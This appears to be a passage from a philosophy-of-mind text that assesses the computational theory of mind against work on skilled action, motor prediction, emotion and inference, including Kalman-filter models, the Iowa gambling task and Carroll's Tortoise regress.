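A follower of Fodor would say that the expert still uses the rules but no longer notices them. Dreyfus argued that the expert stops using them, just as a child stops using training wheels after learning to ride a bicycle without them.

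Dreyfus also denied that the expert represents a goal. A tennis player in good form feels the situation on the court drawing her arm into position, and she couldn't describe the angle of her racket. In an analogy Dreyfus borrowed from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a soap film forms a sphere because each bit of it responds to local forces, and no part of it represents a sphere. For his account of the brain, Dreyfus relied on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described its activity as moving through a landscape of energy levels shaped by past experience. The activity tends to move toward lower levels, and the player's movements follow.

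The description of driving seems accurate, but it covers only what experts experience. Listeners don't experience formants either, yet there is good evidence that their brains represent them. The point about training wheels is fairer, because the fact that a learner once followed conscious rules isn't enough to show that the expert follows unconscious ones.

Dreyfus's own model of learning is a neural network that learns to pair situations with responses as its connections change. Most theorists would call that computing, so his objection counts against the classical version but not the broad one. He allowed that Freeman's landscape contains representations, but only in a very weak sense.

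### What H.M. could and couldn't learn

The best-known evidence that skill is independent of knowledge comes from H.M., a patient whose brain surgery for epilepsy left him unable to form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching the pencil in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember seeing the task before.

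Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that somebody explained the task to H.M. each day. In later research, other patients with amnesia also got better at using unfamiliar tools, but only when somebody told them every day what the tools were for. A tennis player who needed a daily explanation of rackets and serves would not be skilled. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that skill has two components. One is knowledge of facts, such as which action to perform and how to begin it. The other is *motor acuity*, which makes a chosen movement smoother and less variable and may not require such knowledge.

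They also argue that skilled people can make mistakes on purpose. A clown trips as clumsy people do, but he chooses when to trip and takes care not to hurt himself. This case is a problem for Dreyfus because the clown's choice seems to depend on what he knows about tripping and about the audience. A tennis player who switches to a drop shot because her opponent is standing far back also appears to be using a fact.

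Many experts can't put such facts into words. Stanley and Krakauer reply that explaining is a separate skill, citing Fodor's 1968 article. Cats and small children know how to do many things that they can't explain. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, supports Stanley and Krakauer with research on athletes. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that Stanley and Krakauer still treat knowledge and skill as separate kinds of thing.

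This reply supports the view that skilled people use knowledge, but it helps Fodor less than it may seem to. To know a fact, in Stanley and Krakauer's sense, a person needs information that can guide her actions, and she might hold that information in something other than an inner sentence. They also concede that practice may refine a movement without adding any knowledge, and their account doesn't explain that refinement any more than Fodor's instructions did.

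### Predicting one's own movements

Engineers have given psychologists a way to explain it. The difficulty for any moving body is that its senses report late, and a fast reach may be nearly over before the eyes or joints can correct it. Many researchers think the nervous system copes by predicting the results of its own commands, in four steps:

1. It sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy.
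2. A *forward model*, which mimics the mechanics of the arm, uses the copy and the current estimate of the hand's position to predict where the hand will be next and what the senses will register.
3. The actual sensations arrive, and a comparison yields the difference between them and the prediction.
4. The system corrects its estimate by a fraction of that difference, and the next command starts from the corrected estimate.

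In the simplest case, steps 3 and 4 amount to

> new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed position − predicted position)

where K is the fraction. Suppose Ruth reaches for her shoes in a dark hall. The forward model predicts that her hand has moved 10 cm, with a variance of 1, and the sensations from her arm indicate 8 cm, with a variance of 3. The best value of K is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, which gives an estimate of 9.5 cm. This is the same weighting by reliability as for sight and touch, with the prediction in place of one of the senses.

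The weights change as she moves. If she saw her hand just before the light went out, her first estimate was exact. But her muscles never respond exactly as commanded, so suppose each further movement adds 1 to the variance of the prediction.

| Movement | Variance of the prediction | K | Variance of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| second | 1.75 | 0.37 | 1.11 |
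| third | 2.11 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| fourth | 2.24 | 0.43 | 1.28 |
| much later | 2.30 | 0.43 | 1.30 |

At first the system should rely mainly on its prediction. It should then give the senses more weight until the balance settles. Her uncertainty should rise quickly and then level off. Engineers call this method a *Kalman filter*.

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested whether people's errors follow this pattern. Eight men each made 300 movements while holding a handle that could slide only from side to side. Before each movement, a light showed the man his arm for two seconds and then went out. He slowly moved his hand up to 30 cm left or right, stopping when he heard a tone, and then used a trackball in his other hand to move a cursor to where he thought his thumb was. A motor assisted his movement on some trials and resisted it on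 others.

The men overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 cm after one second of movement and then slowly shrank. The variance of their estimates also rose for about a second and then stayed at about 2 square centimetres. The helpful push increased the overestimate and the opposing push reduced it, but neither affected the variance.

A Kalman filter reproduced all of this. If the men had relied only on their commands, the errors would have kept growing, because nothing would have corrected them. The model predicts that they would have underestimated the distance if they had relied only on sensation.

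The fit is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan knew that people tend to overestimate the distance and made the forward model exaggerate the force on the arm to reproduce this. *Forward dynamic models in human motor control* defends the adjustment by citing separate evidence that people reach too short when they point at things. The rise and fall of the error and the effects of the pushes are better evidence, since the adjustment alone doesn't produce them.

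Later experiments separated the comparison in step 3 from what people are trying to do. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes one by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer. Participants moved a hidden hand towards a target on a screen, but the cursor moved at 45 degrees to the hand's direction. When the experimenters explained this, participants aimed at a landmark 45 degrees to the other side of the target and hit the target at once. Over the next trials, however, the cursor drifted away from the target towards the landmark, as if something were still correcting the gap between where they had aimed and where the cursor went.

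The correction continued even though the participants knew what was happening and were succeeding. It resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion in this respect, which persists even when the viewer knows the lines are equal. Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry gave people 320 trials instead of 80. These people learned to shift their aim to make up for the drift, and the error almost disappeared.

Predictive models remain central to the study of movement. The main theoretical dispute in 2025 and 2026 is about where motor commands come from. In *optimal feedback control*, the system chooses the commands that achieve the goal with the least combined effort and error, given its latest estimate of the body's position. In *active inference*, the system predicts the sensations of having already moved, and reflexes move the body until the sensations match. Both theories are computational in the broad sense, and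 neither requires inner sentences. *Flexible intentions* (2023) presents an active inference model of the posterior parietal cortex, a brain area involved in planning movements. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions in Human Posterior Parietal and Motor Cortex* (2025) reports direct recordings from this area in two people with implanted electrodes, who intended to slide, rotate or lift an object with one hand or the other, or watched videos of these actions.

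### Catching a fly ball

A person may also reach the right place without predicting where it is. A baseball fielder has a few seconds to reach the spot where a high ball will land. He could estimate the ball's speed and direction, calculate the landing point and run there. McCarthy's competence cognitivist could describe him as doing this even if he makes no such calculation.

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed an easier way. Suppose a ball flies straight towards the fielder, stays up for four seconds and lands 60 metres from the bat. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball is 15 metres up after one second, 20 after two and 15 after three. The table gives the tangent of the angle at which a fielder who stands still looks up, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him.

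| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m (too far back) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 60 m (the landing point) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 50 m (too far forward) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The tangent rises by the same amount each second only at the landing point. If the rise is slowing down, the fielder should run forwards, and if it is speeding up, he should run back. As long as he keeps the rise steady, he will meet the ball without needing to know where it will land.

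Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a related method in 1995 for balls hit to one side. The fielder runs so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line against the background. They filmed fielders, partly with a camera on the fielder's shoulder, and found that the image stayed close to a straight line. The fielders also ran along curved paths, which would be odd if they had calculated the landing point, since a straight path is the quickest.

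Researchers still disagree about which visual relation fielders keep constant. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people chase virtual balls that sometimes changed course in mid-air. Their results fitted Chapman's method and counted against both the straight line and a calculated trajectory. But an outfielder sometimes turns his back on a ball hit far over his head, as Willie Mays did in the 1954 World Series. He can't keep the ball's image steady while he isn't looking at it, so he must have some idea where it is going. In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues showed that a simulated fielder who plans with a predictive model watches the ball if he has time and otherwise turns and runs.

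Steady running towards a visible ball is the best case for those who want to explain action without a model of the world. But the fielder still has to measure something and reduce an error, much as Watt's governor does, and whether that counts as computation again depends on how broadly we use the word. Inferring the ball's path step by step would fit the classical version much better, but fielders who can see the ball don't seem to need to do this.

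### From an intention to a movement

Skilled typists know what word they are typing but have little idea how they type it. Shepherd reports an experiment in which Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump asked typists who averaged 68 words a minute to type only the letters of a short word that one hand normally types. They became much slower and less accurate because they didn't know which hand typed which letter. Yet when they intend to type "door", the correct fingers move.

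Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, call the question of how this happens the *interface problem*. They argue that intentions are propositional because people reason with them and they can be quite abstract. For example, a tourist can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours before choosing any of them.

Some motor representations represent outcomes such as grasping, since certain motor activity stays the same whether a person uses ordinary pliers, which require closing the hand, or reverse pliers, which require opening it. But motor representations are also subject to the limits of the body. Imagining a movement takes about as long as making it. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or right hand, they make more mistakes if the hand's position would be awkward to adopt. Rotated letters produce no such effect.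 People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which impairs motor representation, don't show this difference between hands and letters when shown the same pictures. Butterfill and Sinigaglia infer that the difference comes from the format of the representations and not from what they are about.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia describe a person strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge her into freezing water. She can reach a lever or a button, and decides to pull the lever. It shouldn't be luck that her hand closes on the lever. Seeing the lever can't fully explain this, because she would have seen it just as well if she had chosen the button. Something could translate her intention into a motor representation, but they object that nobody knows anything about how such a translation would work.

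They suggest that the intention gets its content from the motor representation instead. A person who points to a line on a map and says "Follow this route!" refers to the route without describing it. Similarly, someone who has imagined a movement can think "Do that!", and the motor representation determines what "that" refers to. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie replied that the person must already have picked out the right motor representation, which seems to require the translation that the proposal was meant to avoid. This is a strong reply, because a person can see which line on a map she is pointing to, but she can't see her motor representations in that way.

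Shepherd thinks that an intention can have both formats at once. In a version of the cursor experiment, participants reported before each movement where they were aiming. The automatic correction was strongest around the place they aimed at most often, so the motor system had evidently received the aim in a form it could use. Shepherd grants that some translation may remain, but adds that anyone who believes in several formats of representation has to explain it. *The skill of translating thought into action* also rejects the ban on translation. *The do-able solution to the interface problem* (2025) goes further and denies that intentions are propositional attitudes at all.

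The problem is awkward for Fodor but not hopeless. Computers routinely turn strings of symbols into movements, for example of a printer head. But a printer needs only the string and a table of letter shapes, whereas PULL THE LEVER doesn't specify how far away the lever is or how wide to open the hand. That information has to come from vision, probably as quantities, so rules that apply to the sentence's syntax can't fully determine the movement. If intentions aren't propositional, the problem is worse for Fodor, because intending to do something wouldn't be a relation to an inner sentence.

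### How much of action is classical

The classical version is most successful at explaining the order in which people do things. When Reverend Spooner said "pat my hiccup" for "pick my hat up", he exchanged the ends of two words and left the rest in place. This makes sense if he was fitting separate pieces into a structured plan and put two of them in each other's slots. The psychologist James Reason collected similar slips in other actions. One person unwrapped a sweet, threw it away and put the wrapper in his mouth. Even here the classical version has a rival, a neural network that Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained in 2004 to go through the steps of making coffee. It made humanlike slips when they disturbed its activity, although they had given it no plan with slots.

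The classical version explains little about how a single step of an action is carried out. Wolpert and colleagues describe the estimate of the hand's position with an equation for continuous change, much as van Gelder described the governor. But the estimate stands for the hand's position, and it was wrong by up to 0.9 cm on average, so it is a mental representation in the full sense. The process that updates it is computational by almost any standard except Fodor's classical one. The charge that the computational theory omits action therefore fails, but the story of the little man does misdescribe how the fingers move once he has read the instructions.

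## Emotion

Ruth passes a large dog and fears that it will bite her. Her fear is about something, and we report it with a that-clause, as we do a belief. At another time she is gloomy, but not about anything in particular, so her gloom is a mood. Both fear and gloom may come with bodily feelings such as a pounding heart, but her heart can also pound from running upstairs, without any emotion.

Fodor's account of belief extends most easily to emotions such as Ruth's fear of a dog. On this account, Ruth has an inner sentence that means that the dog will bite her, and she stands to it in the relation characteristic of fearing. That relation still needs to be explained. The account doesn't apply to moods or to a pounding heart. Haugeland doubted that cognitivists could explain moods, and Harnish left emotional processes out of the computational theory.

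### Emotions from beliefs and desires

In *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind*, Reisenzein (2009) builds explicitly on Fodor and tries to explain what fearing and similar relations are. He starts from the *belief–desire theory of emotion*, which holds that beliefs and desires cause emotions, much as they cause actions. Small differences in what a person believes, used to believe and wants are enough to distinguish many emotions.

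| Emotion | What Ruth believes now | What she believed before | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| fear | the dog may bite | anything | that it doesn't |
| relief | the dog won't bite | it might | that it doesn't |
| surprise | the dog has bitten her | it wouldn't | anything |
| hope | she may catch the train | anything | to catch it |
| happiness | she has caught the train | anything | to catch it |
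| disappointment | she has missed the train | she might catch it | to catch it |

Other emotions differ mainly in their subject matter. Pity is unhappiness about someone else's bad luck, and guilt is unhappiness about breaking a rule one wants to keep. The strength of an emotion depends on numerical values. Fear, for example, grows with the probability of the event multiplied by the strength of the aversion to it. If Ruth puts the chance of a bite at 10 per cent and her aversion at 80 out of 100, the product is 8. If the owner shortens the lead and she lowers the chance to 2 per cent, the product falls to 1.6.

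Many psychologists instead hold that an emotion requires a judgement that something is good or bad for oneself. Reisenzein answers that most healthy people believe they are healthy and that this is good for them, yet the thought seldom gives them noticeable joy. According to his theory, this is because their desire to be healthy was satisfied long ago and nothing has changed since. He also reports an experiment in which people won or lost lotteries with different prizes and odds. Their ratings of surprise, disappointment and relief mostly fitted the theory, even at the level of individual participants.

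### From the news to the feeling

Reisenzein proposes a mechanism that supplements Fodor's belief box and desire box with a separate store for new beliefs and two devices that check whatever enters it. One compares each new belief with old beliefs, and the other compares it with desires. His example is Mary, who would like a politician called Schroiber to become chancellor but is fairly sure that he will lose.

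1. Before the news, Mary's memory holds the inner sentence "Schroiber wins the election" with two numbers attached. Her degree of belief is 0.05 and her desire is 50, on a scale from −100 to 100.
2. She hears on television that he has won. The same sentence enters the store for new beliefs with a degree of belief of 1 and no value yet for desire.
3. The first device finds the matching sentence among her old beliefs and calculates how unexpected the news is, which is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.
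4. The second device finds the match among her desires and calculates how welcome the news is, which is 1 × 50 = 50.
5. Her attention turns to the election. Her mind drops the belief that Schroiber would lose and also the desire that he win, because it is now fulfilled. Both signals are strong enough for her to feel them, so she is pleasantly surprised.

If the polls had put Schroiber's chances at 90 per cent, the first signal would have been only 0.1, and Mary would have been pleased but hardly surprised. If she had loathed him, the second signal would have been negative.

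The devices search for a sentence identical to the new one or to its negation, so up to this point the process is as classical as the machine that reasons by modus ponens. But Reisenzein holds that their output is a nonclassical signal, which has no parts and varies in kind and strength, like a sensation of warmth. He identifies the emotion with this signal.

Reisenzein rejects the idea that Mary's emotion results from an inference, in which she reasons that she wanted Schroiber to win, that she now believes he has, and that one of her desires is therefore fulfilled. Nobody seems to notice having such thoughts before feeling pleased. Small children also appear to be pleased and surprised before they acquire the concepts of belief and desire, between the ages of about three and five. Reisenzein therefore compares the two devices to sense organs that monitor beliefs and desires instead of the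 outside world.

The signal indicates to the rest of Mary's mind that a desire has been fulfilled, but not which one. In *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion* (2009), Reisenzein accepts that emotions only seem to be about things. On his explanation, Mary feels pleased just as her attention shifts to the election, so she takes her pleasure to be about it. Oddly for Fodor, then, even fearing that a dog will bite, the kind of emotion that looked most like believing, is partly caused by inner sentences but is not itself a relation to one.

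### Fear that persists against belief

Some people freeze on the glass floor of a tall tower even though they are sure it will hold. If beliefs cause fear, this seems to be the wrong belief to cause it.

Reisenzein replies with evidence about phobias. People with spider phobia often insist that spiders are harmless, but when researchers confronted them with a spider, they judged a bite to be much more likely, and much worse, than other people did. Many also expected the spider to crawl into their clothes. Successful therapy removes these beliefs along with the fear.

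The evidence weakens the popular view that phobics know perfectly well that they are safe. But the fear could have produced the beliefs, since the researchers asked about them while the spider was there, and Reisenzein doesn't claim that the data settle the matter. The glass floor is a harder case for his view. Suppose a visitor puts the chance of falling through at one in a million and her aversion to falling at 100, which gives a product of 0.0001. If she also has a 10 per cent chance of missing a train, and her aversion to missing it is 10, the product is 1. According to the formula, she should be far more afraid of missing the train.

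He could amend the theory in two ways. To explain why people weep over novels, he suggests a further store for things that a person only supposes to be true, and seeing the drop might place "I am falling" in that store. He would then have to explain why imagining a fall at home in an armchair is so much less frightening. Alternatively, the comparing devices might receive the visual system's hypotheses directly, including ones that the person rejects. The fear would then persist as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. I find this second amendment more promising, but it would mean giving up the claim that emotions of this kind always need a belief.

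Infants and animals raise a different difficulty. Reisenzein uses their emotions to argue against the idea that Mary infers her joy, but his own theory still gives any creature with such emotions sentences in a language of thought. In the simple version, surprise also requires the creature to represent negation, because the device has to detect that a new sentence negates an old one. Carey's doubts about logic in babies count against this requirement, yet babies look longer at a toy that seems to pass through a wall, as if surprised. The version with numbers handles this better, because it doesn't need a symbol for "not". A baby who gives "the toy is behind the wall" a degree of belief of 0.05 and then sees it there has an unexpectedness signal of 0.95. But if degrees of belief can produce surprise, it is less clear why they must be attached to a sentence rather than, say, an image or a place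 on a map.

Reisenzein and Junge claim in *Language and Emotion from the Perspective of the Computational Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion* that explaining human emotions requires a language of thought. They have a good case that guilt and envy require a structured representation, since envying Ann for beating Bob differs from envying Bob for beating Ann. But that representation could be one of Smolensky's patterns instead of a sentence in a language of thought.

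### Theories that start with the body

In 1884 the American psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of a bodily reaction. On his account, when people perceive a danger, their bodies react, and their feeling of that reaction is the fear. This reverses the common-sense view that people tremble because they are afraid. James asked readers to imagine a strong emotion without the racing heart, the shallow breath and the weak knees, and thought that only a cold judgement would be left.

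The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that fear, anger and fever produce much the same changes in the internal organs, and that these organs react too slowly to account for sudden emotions. People who have lost most bodily sensation through spinal injuries can still have strong emotions. James's thought experiment shows at most that bodily feelings are part of many emotions, and Reisenzein's theory has trouble explaining even that, because it treats bodily feelings as effects of emotions.

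The neurologist Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* holds that experience attaches bodily reactions to the options a person is considering, and that these reactions steer her away from bad ones, sometimes before she knows they are bad. He wrote that a squirrel fleeing a cat did not weigh up its options: "He saw the cat, was jolted by the body state, and ran." *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a recent review that quotes this passage, calls the evidence against an important role for the body in producing emotions "rather overwhelming" and regards Damasio's hypothesis as an attempt to revive a weakened form of James's theory.

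If Damasio is right, Fodor's model of choice is incomplete, because it includes probabilities and preferences but not bodily feelings. Ruth, for example, would avoid the bus partly because the thought of it makes her stomach tighten.

### The Iowa gambling experiment

The best-known evidence for somatic markers comes from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues devised at the University of Iowa. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins play money, but some also carry a loss. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows.

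| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and his colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. They measured how much each player sweated, and stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask what the player knew. The healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from decks A and B, and to avoid those decks, before they could say the decks were risky. By about card 50 they all had a hunch. Seven could explain the game by about card 80, and the other three still chose well. The patients never sweated in anticipation.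 Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the healthy players knew more than they had said. Bechara and his colleagues had asked only what players knew and how they felt about the game, and people often don't mention tentative ideas when answering such open questions. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the same questions. They asked another 20 to rate each deck, to estimate its average result, its losses and how often those losses occurred, and to choose the deck they would draw from if they could use only one.

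They also changed the definition of a good choice. The $100 decks start well, and deck B brings no loss until its ninth card, so preferring it early is sensible. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far.

With the old questions, the students seemed to choose well on a hunch, as the Iowa players had. With the new ones, most could identify one of the best decks every time the game stopped, including after the first 20 cards. They showed this knowledge more reliably in their answers than in their play. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. The clearest exceptions were a student who drew at random and another who gave her reasons in words instead.

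Maia and McClelland don't claim to have ruled out unconscious bodily signals, since players may know which decks are better without using that knowledge. But if players know this by the time they choose the better decks, their choices aren't evidence that their bodies responded to the difference before they knew about it. The original result was also weaker than its fame suggests, because the healthy players' preference for good decks before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

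Other experiments suggest different explanations for the sweating and the patients' choices. When researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the larger swings, players sweated more before drawing from those decks, so they may have been reacting to the size of the stakes. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, patients with the same kind of brain damage played about as well as healthy people. They may have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay.

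Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, doubt that healthy players are far-sighted. The students drew from deck B an average of 27 times with the old questions and 22 times with the new, detailed ones, but only about 14 times from deck A, though both decks lose the same amount overall. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players like frequent wins and neglect the total. That can't be the whole explanation, because deck D wins as often as B, yet the students who answered the detailed questions drew from D 33 times and from B only 22. Later measurements of sweating have not restored support for the somatic marker hypothesis. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports that losses made players sweat more in one study and gains did in another.

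The patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing from them remain a problem for anyone who thinks that belief and desire are enough to produce a choice. On Fodor's model, they should have stopped unless they didn't care about winning. Maia and McClelland suggest that the damage cut a connection between what the patients knew and what they did. This is reasonable, but Fodor takes that connection for granted in his model.

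Even if the somatic marker hypothesis were correct, it would not refute the broad version of the computational theory. Damasio allows the brain to use a representation of a bodily state in place of the state itself, and a program could easily keep a running score for each deck in the Iowa gambling task and avoid decks with low scores. The score would summarize past results rather than serve as a premise in an inference, so the classical version would explain less of the choice.

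### Guessing why the heart is racing

Other theorists, including Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett, keep the body central to emotion but treat emotion as a kind of inference. On their view, the brain infers the causes of signals from the heart, lungs and stomach, just as it does for light on the retina, using what it expects in the circumstances.

Suppose Ruth's heart pounds in 80 per cent of threatening situations and 10 per cent of safe ones. Near the dog, her brain starts with even odds that there is a threat. By Bayes' theorem the pounding raises the probability to

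> (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

At home, where the starting probability is 0.02, the same pounding raises it only to 0.14. If she has just run upstairs, her heart would be pounding with or without a threat, so her brain can infer almost nothing from the pounding. This answers Cannon's objection that different emotions involve similar bodily changes, because the circumstances distinguish the emotions.

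An early experiment suggested the same thing. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected men with adrenaline and left each with an actor who behaved either giddily or angrily. Men who didn't know what the injection would do tended to take on the actor's mood more than men who did, but the differences were small and later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Better evidence comes from a 2023 study in which a team at Stanford University used light to speed up the hearts of mice. The mice became more cautious in exposed places but did not seem bothered elsewhere. A faster heart therefore affected their behaviour, as James would have expected, but only where there was some danger for it to indicate.

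The calculation needs probabilities and bodily signals, not inner sentences, so it supports only the broad version, as the Bayesian models of perception do. Its conclusion also may not be an emotion, since a doctor could read Ruth's pulse, notice the dog and arrive at the same 0.89 without being frightened. Seth and Barrett would reply that Ruth's brain, unlike the doctor's, is regulating her body and uses its conclusion to prepare her to run. This seems right, but it means that the fear is partly the preparation and not just the inference.

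### An equation for happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, set out to predict how happy people are from one minute to the next. Twenty-six people chose 150 times between a certain amount of money and a gamble, and every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The model predicts the rating from three kinds of recent event:

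> happiness = w₀ + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values + w₃ × prediction errors

The expected value is the average result of a gamble the person chose, and the prediction error is what she got minus that average. The weights, marked w, differ from person to person. The model multiplies each event's effect by a "forgetting factor" for every later trial. The factor averaged 0.61, so after five trials an event has 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of its original effect.

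With invented weights of 4 points per pound for expected values and 8 for prediction errors, someone who starts at 50 would respond like this:

| Gamble (equal odds) | Result | Expected value | Prediction error | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 or nothing | £2 | £1.00 | +£1.00 | 50 + 4 + 8 = 62 |
| £2 or nothing | nothing | £1.00 | −£1.00 | 50 + 4 − 8 = 46 |
| £2 or £1 | £2 | £1.50 | +£0.50 | 50 + 6 + 4 = 60 |
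| £2 or £1 | £1 | £1.50 | −£0.50 | 50 + 6 − 4 = 52 |

The same £2 brings less happiness when she expected more. The real participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not. They rated it 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues then found the same pattern in over 200,000 ratings from 18,420 people who played a short version of the game on smartphones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a replication database, lists a preregistered 2021 replication that mostly confirmed the results.

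Which quantities matter is less settled. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Bastien Blain and Rutledge found that a model based on how likely people thought they were to win, and how far the result differed from that expectation, explained about 60 per cent of the variation in happiness. A model based on amounts of money explained about 45 per cent. But a model that gave wins and losses separate weights did about as well as the first. More recent work has extended the equation to other people and to mental illness. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports that players were also happier when a partner won, though the partner's winnings explained only about a third as much of the variation as their own. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* adds a gradual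 drift in happiness over the session, and the resulting model explained about two-thirds of the variation in three groups of players and 47 per cent in a clinical group.

These results count against one detail of Reisenzein's theory. In his formula, Mary's happiness depends only on how much she wanted Schroiber to win, and her expectations affect only her surprise. But Rutledge's players were happier about the same prize when they had expected less. Reisenzein can repair this, since he allows the two signals to combine before anyone feels them. Rutledge's equation doesn't represent what the happiness is about, so it would treat a win in an election, a bet or a custody case alike once someone had put a value on each.

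### Moods and feeling

That omission helps the equation explain moods. Because the equation adds up recent events, several pleasant surprises can leave a person cheerful after she has stopped thinking about them. Rutledge, Eran Eldar and others later proposed that moods serve to adjust a person's expectations of many related things at once. If Ruth finds better fruit than expected on one tree after another, spring has probably come, and a good mood leads her to expect more from the next tree without having to learn about each one separately.

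Reisenzein suggests that a mood may be a temporary readiness to have certain emotions. His theory also makes it easy to see how someone could be happy about nothing, since no emotion contains its object, and the signal might occur without any thought to attach to. But neither proposal fits well with a mood that lasts for weeks with no good or bad news to explain it. The forgetting factor would wipe out its causes within minutes, and a readiness to be sad still needs a cause, which may be chemical.

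One objection is that all these theories explain only what causes emotions and what emotions do. Putnam would not have considered this a fault, since he defined mental states by their causes and effects. The objection is fair against Rutledge's equation, which predicts a rating on a slider without defining happiness. It is less fair against Reisenzein, who says what an emotion is and gives it a role in updating beliefs and desires.

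Whether these theories explain why an emotion *feels* like anything is a separate question. Reisenzein's signals vary in kind and strength, as feelings do, which is some support for identifying the two. He allows for unconscious emotions, whose signals are too weak for the person to notice, and suggests that stronger signals become conscious because they are available to the whole mind. But a programmer could easily write Mary's two comparing devices and make their output available to every part of the program, and hardly anyone would think that the program felt pleased about the election.

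## Whether the theory explains inference itself

Critics who say that the computational theory explains only inference usually grant that it does explain inference. Some philosophers deny even that, because they think a device that writes "the street is wet" by matching shapes isn't inferring anything, however reliable it is. Fodor continued to think that such a device showed how deduction could work, but he stopped believing that anything like it could explain how people decide what to believe.

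### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what reasoning consists in. In an example like his, a woman remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had distinguished quick, automatic "System 1" thinking from "System 2" thinking, which takes effort and attention. Boghossian places the woman's reasoning in between, at "System 1.5", because it is quick but still something she consciously does. His question covers reasoning at this level and above.

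His answer includes what he calls the Taking Condition. To infer something, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. This excludes cases where one thought merely causes another, as when the man in Fodor's example saw his upside-down watch and remembered his message.

Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, sets out a similar objection about computers. Suppose someone believes P, believes that if P then Q, and these two beliefs cause her to believe Q. She may not have inferred Q, because the two beliefs may have caused her belief in Q in the wrong way. According to the objection, she has inferred Q if and only if she also recognises that Q follows and this recognition helps to bring about her belief. A computer's symbols follow one another in the right order, but the computer doesn't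 recognise that some of them support others.

Kuczynski reports that Fodor replies that a computation is itself an inference, but a purely formal one. "Fred is an elephant, so Fred is an animal" is a good inference, but a machine that handles only form could not make it, because it depends on what the nouns mean. "Fred is an elephant, so Fred is either an elephant or an aardvark" is valid whatever the nouns mean. Fodor thinks a process that reliably makes such transitions because of their form is already inferring.

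By itself this reply just denies what the objector asserts. A puzzle from the nineteenth century gives a reason to side with Fodor.

### The Tortoise's list

In 1895 the logician Lewis Carroll published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. His example came from geometry, but the wet street example works equally well.

- A: It rained last night.
- B: If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
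- Z: The streets are wet.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z. Achilles tells him that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this down as another premise, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise has him write that down as D. They can continue like this forever without the Tortoise accepting Z.

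Kuczynski doesn't mention Carroll, but the objection he sets out starts the same regress. If two beliefs can cause a third without any inference, it is hard to see why adding a belief about what follows from what would make the process an inference. The three beliefs could also cause the conclusion in the wrong way. If the thinker must recognise that all three support it, she needs a fourth belief, and so on. Denying that this recognition is a premise doesn't help, since it still has to lead her to the conclusion in the right way.

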